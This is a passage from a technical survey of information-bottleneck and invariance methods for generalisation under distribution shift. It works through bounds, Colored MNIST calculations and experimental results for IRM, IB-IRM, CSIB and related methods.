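Suppose the pictures show only the background, which matches the animal 90% of the time in the training data and 50% of the time in the test data, and the two sets are the same size. The concept shift is 0.102 nats and α is ½, so the training and test errors must add up to at least 0.20 nats. A model that assigns the matching animal a probability of 70% reaches this limit, with errors of 0.116 nats in training and 0.087 in testing, but finding that model requires test data. A model that fits the training data perfectly assigns the matching animal 90%, and its test error is 0.511 nats.

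The limit depends on the mix of the two datasets. If test examples made up only 10% of the combined data, it would fall to 0.048 nats, although the shift and the model's test error would stay the same. The theorem therefore proves that a perfect fit to the training data causes test errors under concept shift, but it is less useful for estimating their size.

#### Information loss and latent error

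An encoder divides the test error into two parts. With c(y|z) as the classifier, Federici and colleagues show that

test error ≤ I_test(X;Y|Z) + KL(p_test(y|z)‖c(y|z))

The first term is *information loss*, the information about the test label that is in the input but not in Z. The second is the *latent test error*, which measures how much the classifier differs from the true relation between representation and label in the test data. For a deterministic encoder, the two sides of the bound are equal.

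Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to make ERM fail, shows how the two parts trade off. The label says whether a digit is low or high, but is wrong 25% of the time. Each digit also has one of two colours, which matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test environment. If the training environments are the same size, these proportions determine the errors of four simple encoders, each followed by the best classifier for the training data. In nats:

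| What Z keeps | Train error | Test information loss | Latent test error | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit class and colour | 0 | 0 | 1.105 | 1.105 |
| Only colour | 0.068 | 0.049 | 1.399 | 1.447 |
| Only digit class | 0.208 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |
| Nothing | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.417 |

If Z keeps all the information in the input, including colour, the classifier fits the training data best but does poorly in the test environment. In this sense, discarding information is necessary. The classifier could also ignore the colour in Z, but ordinary training would not lead it to do so, because colour helps on the training data.

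Discarding information is not sufficient to reduce the test error, because removing the digit and keeping the colour raises it from 1.105 to 1.447 nats. Among these four encoders, the ordinary bottleneck selects the one that keeps both features for β below about 0.11, only the colour for β between 0.11 and 0.39, and neither above 0.39. It never selects the digit alone, which takes up as much information as the colour but predicts the training label less well. Increasing compression therefore first raises the test error, then lowers it only by making the classifier guess.

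Federici and colleagues also bound the latent test error. For each value of z that occurs in both datasets, this error is small if the classifier fits the training data well and the *latent concept shift*, I(Y;T|Z), is small. The theorem measures the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and gives no guarantee for values of z that never occur in training. Training data contain no examples from the test side of T, so a method can't calculate I(Y;T|Z) during training either and needs a substitute for it.

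### Four criteria for what to discard

Federici and colleagues compare four penalties on the encoder. The bottleneck penalises I(X;Z), and the other three use a variable D that records each example's environment:

- *Independence* penalises I(Z;D), so that representations have the same distribution in every environment.
- *Sufficiency* penalises I(Y;D|Z), so that the same representation implies the same label probabilities everywhere. IRM aims at this.
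- *Separation* penalises I(Z;D|Y), so that cows, for example, have the same distribution of representations everywhere.

Sufficiency guarantees that there is no latent concept shift if only the environment and chance determine which examples end up in the training data. In that case I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;D|Z), and sufficiency makes the right-hand side zero. But the right-hand side covers all environments, including those in the test data, so, as with IRM, a spurious correlation that stays constant across the training environments cannot be detected from the training data. A similar bound for separation also holds when the selection of data depends on the label, but it has an extra term for changes in label proportions: I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(Z;D|Y).

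The experiments used Colored MNIST and two variants. In one variant some digits are more frequent in some environments, and in the other some labels are. Digit and colour together contain everything the pictures say about the label, so the researchers could calculate each penalty exactly and optimise it directly. The table shows whether a strong penalty removed the latent test error without also discarding everything:

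| Criterion | Original dataset | Digit frequencies vary | Label frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No | No | No |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separation | Yes | No | Yes |

Independence fails on the original dataset because the two colours are equally common in every environment, so an encoder that keeps only the colour satisfies the criterion but has the highest test error of the four encoders above. Separation fails when digit frequencies vary, because even the digit then depends on the environment. No representation can satisfy sufficiency when label frequencies vary.

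Sufficiency selects the digit on the original dataset, but only weakly. An encoder that keeps both features violates sufficiency by only 0.009 nats, because 80% and 90% are close. Keeping only the digit raises training error by 0.208 nats, so the penalty needs a weight above about 24 before the digit-only encoder scores better.

Trainable versions of these criteria often did worse than the criteria themselves. IRM was far from the best solution on both variants, including the one where sufficiency works. The adversarial implementation of separation was unstable and had difficulty reducing the test error on the variant where separation works. The information that VIB discarded depended on the network's architecture. When digit frequencies varied, neither independence nor separation improved on VIB, which used no environment labels.

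### Treating environments as a random sample

With two datasets, a guarantee has to refer to the particular test set. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, instead treat environments as random draws from a larger population, such as hospitals from all the hospitals in a country. They then ask how likely it is that a classifier's error in new environments will be far from its average. (They write R for the representation and use Z for an input with its label. The formulas below keep Z for the representation.)

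Let L be a classifier's average loss over the whole population of environments and L_test its average loss in the test environments, which are independent of the training environments. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then for any tolerance ε

P(|L_test − L| ≥ ε) ≤ [M/(ε√2)]·√I(X,Y;D)

The proof has three steps. First, a bounded loss can differ between one environment and the whole population by at most M√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between their distributions. Averaging this over environments turns the divergence into I(X,Y;D). Markov's inequality then turns the bound on the average difference into a bound on the probability of a large difference, which introduces the division by ε.

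I(X,Y;D) is a property of the data that training cannot change. But the same argument works with the representation in place of the input, and an encoder can reduce I(Z,Y;D), which is the sum of I(Z;D) and I(Y;D|Z). For losses such as the error rate, Dong and colleagues also derive a version without the second part:

P(L_test − L ≥ ε) ≤ [M/(ε√2)]·√I(Z;D) + 2L\*/ε

I(Z;D) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of representations in one environment and their distribution in the whole population, so the earlier bounds on output distributions are relevant. L\* is the lowest loss that any classifier using Z can achieve across the population. Dong and colleagues describe L\* as a measure of label noise, but it also rises when the encoder discards information about the label.

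#### How tight is it?

For a loss between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.2, no label noise and I(Z;D) = 0.02 nats, the failure probability is at most √0.02/(0.2√2) = 0.5. The bound reaches 1 when I(Z;D) = 0.08 nats, so it is uninformative at that value and above.

These are very small amounts of information. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of environment and Z is one bit, which equals 1 for 60% of examples in one kind and 40% in the other. Then I(Z;D) is 0.020 nats. The error rate in either kind can differ from the average by at most 0.1, so a test environment can never miss the tolerance, yet the bound on the probability of a miss is one half. With 70% and 30%, I(Z;D) is 0.082 nats and the bound exceeds 1. If Z distinguishes the two kinds perfectly, I(Z;D) is 0.693 nats and the bound is 2.9.

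Label noise makes the bound vacuous even faster. At a tolerance of 0.2, the second term is 10L\*, so it reaches 1 when the unavoidable error rate L\* is 10%. On Colored MNIST, the best stable feature is wrong 25% of the time, which would make the term 2.5.

Dong and colleagues improve the first bound when the test environments are independent. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a representation that determines the label, the improved bound is I(Z;D)/(2mε²), where m is the number of test environments. In the example, this gives 0.25 for one environment and 0.025 for the average over ten. Results can still be poor in some of the ten hospitals when the average is good.

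A small gap in error between environments also does not imply a small error. If label proportions are the same in every environment, the collapsed encoder has I(Z,Y;D) = 0, so the first kind of bound guarantees that its error will not vary between environments, even though its predictions ignore the input.

#### Which terms need unseen data

I(Z;D), I(X,Y;D) and L\* all refer to the whole population of environments, most of which are not in the training data. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating I(Z;D) from the training environments. They argue that this is a good substitute if the trained weights W carry little information about any single training environment Dᵢ, meaning that I(W;Dᵢ) is small. I(W;Dᵢ) also appears in their bound on the gap between training environments and the population, much as I(φ;S) does in the theorem for unshifted data. It motivates their training method, inter-domain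 distribution matching (IDM), which makes gradients and representations similar across training environments.

The argument for the substitute works only if the ratio of two densities is bounded. The proof bases this on the distributions having the same support, but distributions with the same support can have an unbounded density ratio, as in the earlier Gaussian example with a rising variance.

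Estimating an environment's distribution from small batches is difficult, even for the training environments. Dong and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, if a representation has more than b + 1 dimensions, infinitely many environments assign the same probability to any given batch of b points. A typical image network has a 2,048-dimensional representation and might train on batches of 32.

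#### The link to compression

The total shift in the representation and label can also be written as I(Y;D) + I(Z;D|Y). The environment affects Z only through the input, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(Z;D|Y) = I(Z;D,Y) − I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y)

An encoder with no excess information therefore produces the same distribution of representations for cows in every environment. If label proportions are also the same in every environment, so that I(Y;D) is zero, then I(X;Z|Y) bounds the whole shift and therefore the probability of failure. This is the most direct theoretical argument that a bottleneck helps in new environments. Unlike most of the analysis by Ahuja and colleagues, it is not restricted to linear models.

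The condition on label proportions matters. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in half the hospitals and 50% in the others. I(Y;D) is then 0.102 nats, so at a tolerance of 0.2 the bound is above 1 for every encoder, even one that always outputs the correct diagnosis.

The inequality also requires the excess information, I(X;Z|Y), to be low across all environments. If the background matches the animal in every training picture, an encoder that keeps only the background has no excess information in training. If equally many pictures are added from new environments where the background matches half the time, the excess information on the combined data is 0.562 nats. This increase cannot be measured from the original pictures alone, so the theorem does not guarantee low error under shift just because I(X;Z|Y) is low in training.

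### A linear-Gaussian case with an explicit solution

Stronger assumptions allow more concrete guarantees. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) assumes prior knowledge of which variables form the label's *Markov blanket*. These are the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given their values, the remaining variables provide no further information about the label.

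The method trains on labelled data from one source and predicts missing labels in a new one, using only the blanket variables M. Its main assumption is that p(y|m) is the same in both sources. The distribution of M may change, and so may anything outside the blanket.

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian with linear relations, the encoder has the explicit solution of Chechik and colleagues, with the blanket variables M as the input. Javidian proves that leaving out the other variables loses nothing at any level of compression. If the label is a single number, at most one direction in M correlates with it, and the final regression cancels any rescaling of that direction. The method therefore makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on M, so its robustness comes from the choice of variables and the invariance assumption rather than from compression.

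#### The finite-sample guarantee

Let the *excess error* be the mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor from M. With p blanket variables and n labelled examples, Javidian shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

source excess error ≤ constant × [p + ln(1/δ)]/n

The constant depends on the scale of the data and on how close the blanket variables are to being linearly dependent. At δ = 0.05, reducing the number of variables p from 64 to 5 tightens the bound by making the fraction about eight times smaller. The theorem covers only the linear-Gaussian method. A neural version, which applies VIB to the blanket variables, has no such guarantee.

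The excess error on the target data is at most ρ times the source excess error, where ρ is the largest ratio of target density to source density over the blanket variables. ρ is the same kind of quantity as C and has the same weakness. It is infinite if a Gaussian variable's mean shifts while its variance stays the same, or if its variance increases. The excess error of a linear predictor stays finite in these cases because it depends only on the means and covariances of the target data. For example, doubling every value of the blanket variables quadruples the excess error.

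#### When invariance fails slightly

Let Δ(m) be the difference between the best target and source predictions given blanket values m. With unlimited source data, using the source predictor adds exactly E[Δ(M)²] to the target error, where the expectation is over the target distribution. A small Δ therefore adds little error, since halving Δ cuts the added error to a quarter. With limited data, the target error also includes an interaction term between Δ and the estimation error. Javidian bounds this term by twice the average product of their absolute values.

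For example, suppose the label has variance 1 in the source and causes M, which equals the label plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction is M/2. If the label's variance rises to 4 in the target, the best prediction becomes 0.8M, even though the mechanism that produces M has not changed. Δ is 0.3M and M now has variance 5, so the added error is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. The source predictor has a mean squared error of 1.25 in the target, compared with 0.80 for the best predictor.

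This example shows that a change in the label's own distribution can break invariance when the blanket includes effects of the label. One of Javidian's simulated shifts makes such a change, so it tests the method outside its guarantee. The paper recommends checking for violations by comparing source and target prediction errors, but this requires some target labels, which the basic setting does not provide.

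#### Experiments

In a simulated example, some variables outside the blanket correlate with the label's causes in the source, and the correlation reverses in the target. The blanket method reached an R² of 0.82 in the target, while the same method applied to all the variables scored −15.89. Javidian attributes the failure to the bottleneck's bias toward the many misleading variables. However, his theorem implies that the two methods would make identical predictions with unlimited source data, because those variables add no information about the label once the causes are known. The failure must therefore come from estimation error or implementation details.

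A larger simulation, based on a 64-variable genetic network, shifted three variables and hid one trait. The linear blanket method scored an R² of 0.567, compared with 0.121 for its VIB version and −1.77 for an ordinary neural network. The simulated relations were linear, which favoured the linear method.

The real data came from human immune cells under two chemical treatments, with 853 cells for training and 913 for testing. Across ten signalling molecules, the linear method's R² ranged from −0.25 for Jnk to 0.92 for Akt. It tied with a Bayesian network fitted to the source data on five molecules, including Jnk and Akt, and beat it on the other five, by the widest margin on Erk (0.918 against 0.297). The VIB version had a higher R² than the linear method on Plcg and PIP2, but its R² on PKA was −4.67, against 0.455 for the linear method.

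## Combining compression with invariance across training environments

Javidian's guarantee requires knowing in advance which variables have a stable relation to the label. With training data from several environments, a method can try to identify these variables from the data, since a relation that changes between environments is not stable. IRM checks for such changes, but its objective doesn't favour discarding redundant features. The bottleneck objective does, though it doesn't take differences between environments into account. Ahuja and colleagues combined the two methods and worked out when each is necessary.

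### Fully and partially informative features

A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The invariant features are *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once we know them. They are *partially informative* if the rest of the input still adds some information in at least one environment.

Ahuja and colleagues expect invariant features to be fully informative about the label in most human-labelled datasets, because a person labelling a photograph of a cow looks at the cow, not the grass. Blurred photographs are an exception, since the person may rely on the background. In Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative, because the colours follow the final labels, including the wrong ones, and so carry information about the label noise that the digit does not.

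The earlier two-bit pictures of cows and camels show why IRM can fail when the invariant feature is fully informative. Each picture has a shape and a background, both coded as +1 or −1. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the shape and any weight between −1 and 1 on the background makes no training errors, so it is optimal in every environment, however often the background matches the shape. IRM accepts all these classifiers, even if more environments are added. Compression favours the classifier that ignores the background, because keeping only the shape retains less information than keeping both bits.

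The earlier exclusive-or example had the opposite problem, since IRM could reject the spurious bit but compression selected it. Ahuja and colleagues also combine the two examples into one that needs both constraints. Suppose the recorded label departs from the animal's shape 25% of the time, and the background departs from the shape 10% of the time in every training environment. Each file also has a tag copied from the recorded label, with errors in 10% of files in one environment and 20% in the other. If the environments are the same size, the pooled values in nats are:

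| What Z keeps | Cost, I(X;Z) | Information about the label, I(Z;Y) | Same label probabilities in both environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.693 | 0.131 | Yes |
| Background | 0.693 | 0.082 | Yes |
| Shape and background | 1.018 | 0.131 | Yes |
| Tag | 0.693 | 0.270 | No |
| Shape and tag | 1.324 | 0.339 | No |

Compression alone selects an encoder that uses the tag. Invariance alone excludes the tag but does not favour keeping only the shape over keeping both the shape and the background. Together they select an encoder that keeps only the shape, as long as β is below about 0.19. Above that, an encoder that keeps nothing scores better.

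As with the background in the earlier example of two countries, IRM rejects the tag only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities.

### What the theorems require

Ahuja and colleagues call their combined method *IB-IRM*. It selects the classifier whose output has the lowest entropy among those that have an average training error below a threshold and are optimal, given their representation, in every training environment. *IB-ERM* is the same except that it does not require optimality in every environment.

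Their theorems on classification assume that an unknown invertible linear map mixes the invariant and spurious features to produce the input. The label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features lie on, and noise flips it with probability q < ½. A method succeeds if its error rate is q in every environment that satisfies these assumptions.

The first theorem shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if the training values of the invariant features are bounded and there is a gap between the two classes. For example, suppose two measurements describe an animal's shape. Both lie between 1.5 and 2.5 for every cow in training and between −2.5 and −1.5 for every camel. The rules "cow if x₁ + x₂ > 0" and "cow if x₁ + 1.1x₂ > 0" both fit these data perfectly, but they disagree about an animal at (10, −9.5). The training data do not determine which rule is right, and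 a test environment could consist entirely of animals on which the rules disagree.

Linear regression does not have this problem, because sufficiently varied training data determine the slope, and the same slope applies at any distance from those data. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM succeeds in linear regression with more than 2d suitably varied environments, where d is the number of input dimensions, even if every feature later moves outside its training range.

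For classification, Ahuja and colleagues therefore assume *support overlap* of the invariant features, which means that the values of these features in new environments must stay within the training support, although their frequencies may change. If every combination of invariant and spurious values also stays within the training support, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with classifiers that use the spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both fail. In the two-bit example, a classifier with weights of 1 on the shape and 0.5 on the background makes no errors in training, but a background value of −3 outweighs the shape of a cow. Both methods fail in the sense that their optimal solutions include classifiers like this one, although training may not find one.

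IB-ERM and IB-IRM can succeed even when the spurious features take new values. The theorem requires that, in training, the spurious features equal a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise with a mean of zero. It also sets the error threshold at q. The proof compares two classifiers:

1. A linear classifier that uses the spurious features has a score equal to a function of the invariant features plus a multiple of the noise.
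2. The noise can push the score in either direction. A classifier that makes no avoidable training errors must therefore also be right when the noise is absent.
3. A second classifier that computes only the noise-free part of the score, directly from the invariant features, thus makes the same training decisions.
4. Its score has lower entropy, because adding independent noise to a variable raises its entropy.

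The lowest-entropy classifier therefore puts no weight on the spurious features. For continuous features, the weights need a minimum size, or the method could reduce the entropy by shrinking the score without changing any decision.

The theorem's other half covers linear regression with partially informative features. With enough varied environments, IRM and IB-IRM succeed while ERM and IB-ERM fail. Compression contributes nothing to this result, because only two predictors satisfy the invariance condition, the ideal one and one that always outputs zero, and the error threshold already rules out the zero predictor. A further result covers classification problems like the one with file tags, but it assumes that the invariant features are binary and that their distribution and that of the label noise are the same in every environment.

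Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which kind of features a dataset has, because it is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both cases.

### The training loss

In practice, penalties replace the constraints. With Rₑ as the average loss in environment e and Φ as the network's output, the loss is

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² + γVar(Φ)], with the gradient taken at w = 1

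The second term is the gradient penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for IRM. It multiplies the output by a dummy number w and measures how fast the loss would change if w moved away from 1. If a small change in w would reduce the loss in some environment, the classifier is not optimal there. The third term replaces entropy with variance, relying on the Gaussian upper bound described earlier.

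On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour and is 85% confident is overconfident in the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time, and underconfident in the one where it matches 90% of the time. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to w is 0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, so the squared gradients add up to only 0.015. A classifier that uses only the digit and is 75% confident has no penalty, but its total cross-entropy over the two environments is 0.279 nats higher. λ must therefore exceed about 19 before the digit classifier has the lower penalised loss, which is one reason the results depend so heavily on λ.

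The variance penalty also speeds up learning in the two-bit example. Ordinary gradient descent with an exponential loss does approach the shape-only classifier, but very slowly. With a weight of w_s on the shape and w_b on the background, and a background that matches with probability p, the variance of the score is

w_s² + w_b² + 2(2p − 1)w_s·w_b

The last term appears because the two bits are correlated. At the optimum, its effect on w_b exactly cancels the gain from using the background, so w_b is zero. Ordinary weight decay lacks this term and leaves some weight on the background.

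For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, Ahuja and colleagues find that, after a fixed training time, the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight is at most 0.001 with the penalty and at least 0.09 without it. These bounds are loose. In a direct solution of the same equations, the ratio with the penalty falls to 0.001 after about 17 units of time, while the ratio without the penalty is still about 0.40.

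#### Where the gradient penalty fails

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that published criticisms of the gradient penalty, including those by Kamath and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2021, also apply to their own loss. They mention that the penalty can fail in nonlinear models and is difficult to tune.

The penalty can fail even in a linear model, because it tests only whether scaling the whole output up or down would help. Consider a simplified Colored MNIST in which the label, digit and colour are each +1 or −1. The digit matches the label 90% of the time. Colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. With a squared-error loss, these two predictors both have a gradient penalty of zero in both training environments:

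| Predictor | Error, first training environment | Error, second training environment | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × digit | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 0.625 × digit + 0.331 × colour | 0.235 | 0.302 | 0.765 |

The full IRM condition would rule out the second predictor, because the best combination of digit and colour differs between the training environments. The gradient penalty does not rule it out, so its lower training error makes it the preferred solution.

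Adding the variance penalty does not help here. For any linear predictor that takes these two bits as input and has a gradient penalty of zero, the squared error equals 1 minus the variance of the output. If γ is below 1, the loss is lowest for the predictor with the highest output variance, which uses colour. If γ is above 1, the loss is lowest when the output is always zero.

A nonlinear network can also avoid the penalty by satisfying the full IRM condition at every training input while still relying on colour for inputs outside the training support, where no penalty computed from the training data applies.

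### The original experiments

Ahuja and colleagues first used linear unit tests, a set of small synthetic problems that Aubin and colleagues published in 2021. They tried 20 hyperparameter settings for each method, chose among them with data from the training environments, and averaged over 50 random datasets. An *oracle* trained on data with shuffled spurious features shows what a model can achieve without shortcuts. The regression scores are mean squared errors and the others are error rates:

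| Test and number of environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, partially informative, 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Cows and camels, fully informative, 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels, fully informative, 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Classification, partially informative, 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
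| Classification, partially informative, 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The cow-and-camel test makes the animal features a hundred times smaller than the background features, so the shortcut is much easier to learn. IB-ERM nearly eliminated the errors, as the theory predicts. IB-IRM did the same with three environments, but with six its error rate was 43%, and almost all the benefit of compression was lost, although more environments should not hurt. On the partially informative tests, IRM did slightly better than IB-IRM or about the same. IB-IRM was therefore never clearly the best of the four methods on these tests.

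The image tests gave the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, covariate shift | 60.27 | 71.80 | 61.49 | 71.79 |
| Coloured MNIST, original | 16.84 | 50.24 | 66.98 | 67.67 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.80 | 56.40 | 54.60 | 54.10 |
| COCO | 22.70 | 31.66 | 18.47 | 25.10 |

In the covariate-shift version of coloured MNIST, the digit determines the label, with one class for each of the ten digits. Each digit is assigned its own colour. It always appears in that colour in one training environment, and does so 90% of the time in the other, where it otherwise takes a random colour. All test colours are random. Compression improved accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and adding the IRM penalty made no difference. Compression closed only about 30% of the gap to the oracle, which scored 99.03%, although Ahuja and colleagues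 describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle on datasets of this kind.

The results on the original version need more caution. Ahuja and colleagues chose the hyperparameters using examples from the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done. When they instead validated on 5% of the data from the training environments, every method scored between 16% and 19%. IB-ERM's 50.24% is also no better than guessing between two classes. This fits the earlier calculation for Colored MNIST, in which stronger compression first kept only the colour and then kept nothing.

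Terra Incognita consists of wildlife photographs from four of the camera locations that Beery and colleagues used. The table gives results for one held-out location, from three runs of an image network pretrained on other photographs. IB-ERM scored 6.6 points higher than ERM, which looks promising, but ERM's standard deviation was 4.4 points, and IB-IRM did no better than IRM.

In the COCO test, each of ten object classes had a particular background colour in 80% of training images, and the test images used new colours. IB-ERM scored nearly nine points higher than ERM, but adding the IRM penalty removed most of that gain. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help IB-IRM, since they fixed both penalty weights at 1 for this dataset. That is plausible, but tuning needs data that show which penalty to rely on, and data from the training environments did not show this on the original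 coloured MNIST.

### The Invariant Information Bottleneck

These theorems concern linear models. For a nonlinear mixture, Ahuja and colleagues suggest first recovering the underlying features and then applying the linear method to them. They note that existing techniques for the first step need strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, instead build a loss for neural networks directly from information terms. With D as the environment, their objective is

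minimise −I(Z;Y) + λI(Y;D|Z) + βI(X;Z)

The middle term is the sufficiency criterion that Federici and colleagues analysed.

For the other two terms, Li and colleagues use the VIB bounds. For the middle one, they train two predictors on the same representation, one that sees only Z and another that also receives the environment. Since

I(Y;D|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,D)

the difference between the two predictors' losses indicates how much the environment helps. It is only an estimate, because each loss is an upper bound on its own entropy and the difference of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. The signal can also be very weak, as in the earlier calculation of sufficiency for Colored MNIST.

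Li and colleagues add compression mainly to remove *pseudo-invariant features*, combinations of spurious features that look stable in the training environments. For example, suppose the label is coded as ±1, and two measurements of the background average 1 and 2 times the label in one environment, and 2 and 1 times the label in the other. Each measurement's relation to the label changes, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both environments. If the noise is also the same, I(Y;D|Z) is zero for the sum, so the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition. In a new environment where both measurements average −1 times the label, the sum predicts the wrong animal. A third training environment could expose the problem, but in the linear case each extra environment identifies roughly one spurious feature, so problems with many spurious features need many environments.

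Compression is also meant to counter *geometric skews*. Suppose most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier can use the background for most pictures and the animal's shape for the rest. This takes smaller weights than classifying every picture by shape, so training methods that favour small weights favour this shortcut. This can happen even if shape predicts the label perfectly.

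The argument for compression is that two features together never contain less information about the input than one of them alone, since I(X;[Z₁,Z₂]) ≥ I(X;Z₁). But the inequality also holds if Z₁ is the pseudo-invariant feature and Z₂ is the stable one. Li and colleagues' example avoids this problem by assuming that neither the pseudo-invariant feature nor the skewed one can minimise the training error alone. If a pseudo-invariant feature predicts the training label better than the stable feature does, strong compression can keep the pseudo-invariant feature instead of the stable one, as in the exclusive-or example.

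Li and colleagues report clear gains over IRM on synthetic data with these two problems. On seven real datasets, they report an average improvement over 13 other methods of 0.9% in the abstract but 0.7% in the introduction. In 2024, researchers in task-oriented communication, where a device sends a server only the features needed for a task, adopted the same combination of compression and invariance.

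### When the shortcut has less entropy

The theorem supporting IB-IRM assumes that, in training, the spurious features equal a function of the invariant features plus noise. This noise gives the spurious features extra entropy, which compression can remove. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) examines what happens when the dependence between the two kinds of features has a different form.

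In their first counterexample, the invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus noise of −1 or +1. The sign of the invariant feature determines the label, apart from random flips. The spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. It therefore predicts the sign of the invariant feature perfectly and has zero entropy within each environment, so IRM and IB-IRM accept it. In the test environment, the spurious feature is always 1 and the noise is −2 or +2. The invariant feature is then −1 or 3, both of which occurred in training, but a classifier that uses the spurious feature is wrong half the time.

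In the second counterexample, the spurious feature follows the label, and its sign always matches the label during training. The invariant feature takes six equally likely values, −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, with an entropy of 1.792 nats. The spurious feature takes only two values in each training environment, ±1 in one and ±0.5 in the other, with an entropy of 0.693 nats in each. IB-IRM selects the spurious feature, so every prediction is wrong when that feature's sign reverses in the test environment.

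Part of the entropy gap in the second example comes from the restriction to linear encoders. A nonlinear encoder could store only the sign of the invariant feature, which also has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The two encoders would then score equally on the training objective if there were no label noise, but with label noise the encoder that uses the spurious feature would still score better because that feature matches the noisy labels exactly.

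Deng and Jia prove more generally that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail if a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the labels across all the training environments and the invariant features have more entropy than the spurious ones in each environment. When the spurious features depend on the label and each class has its own typical values in each environment, such a boundary probably exists if the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions. This can be easy to satisfy, since images have many dimensions and most datasets have few environments.

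#### Asking about altered examples

Deng and Jia's remedy, *counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB)*, asks a person to label a few altered examples. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear encoder with IB-ERM.
2. Split the input into the directions that the encoder uses and those that it ignores, using a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set every direction that the encoder uses to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the ignored directions alone.
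4. Ask someone to label both copies.
5. If the labels are the same, treat the directions in use as spurious, delete them from the data and start again. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

For instance, if the encoder had learned the background, the two copies would show the same animal against very different backgrounds and have the same label. The method can work with a single training environment because the person supplies the information that other methods are designed to extract from differences between environments.

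Deng and Jia prove that CSIB succeeds for the kind of dependence that Ahuja and colleagues assumed and for both kinds in the counterexamples, though for the kind in the first counterexample the spurious features must also separate the labels. They replace support overlap with the weaker condition that any linear classifier optimal for the invariant features in training is also optimal for them in the test environments. In the earlier example with two measurements of shape, doubling every measurement would move most animals outside the training support, but any linear rule without a constant term that was right before would still be right. Their result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the weaker condition excludes test environments such as the one at (10, −9.5).

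CSIB requires someone to recognise the altered example, which may be difficult if the encoder's directions are arbitrary combinations of pixels. The test also depends on the encoder having isolated the spurious features. If the encoder uses both the animal and the background, the labels of the two copies can differ, and CSIB keeps the shortcut.

Deng and Jia tested the method on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious dimensions. With one training environment, the average error rates were:

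| Synthetic data | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features have less entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Spurious features have less entropy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Spurious features have less entropy, but invariant features separate the classes more widely | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the last row, compression raised ERM's error rate from 16% to 50%. ERM had mostly used the invariant features because they separated the classes by a wide margin, and the compression penalty pushed the model towards the shortcut. When a random rotation mixed the features in that test, CSIB had an error rate of 21%, compared with 17% for ERM and 9% for IRM. Deng and Jia attribute CSIB's remaining errors to the use of variance in place of entropy.

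Deng and Jia also used a coloured MNIST with the same noise rates as the original. ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.94%, IRM 20.39%, IB-IRM 43.84% and CSIB 60.03%. Only CSIB did better than guessing. The scores for IRM and IB-IRM are far below the 66.98% and 67.67% that Ahuja and colleagues reported. Deng and Jia used 10,000 images per training environment instead of 25,000, which may explain part of the difference. The difference also fits the evidence that these methods are very sensitive to tuning.

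## Tests on corrupted, adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

The experiments on coloured digits changed how a spurious feature relates to the label. Other experiments leave the label alone and alter the picture, or show the network something unlike its training data. They measure three different things:

- *Corruption tests* apply damage such as blur or noise without regard to the network, then measure accuracy. The bounds on shifted output distributions are relevant here, but they give no guarantee once the damaged pictures leave the training support.
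- *Adversarial tests* search for a small change that makes the network fail. What matters is stability for each input, which a low I(X;Z) does not ensure.
- *Detection tests* mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how well a score separates them. The compression term provides such a score, but a good score does not imply a correct label.

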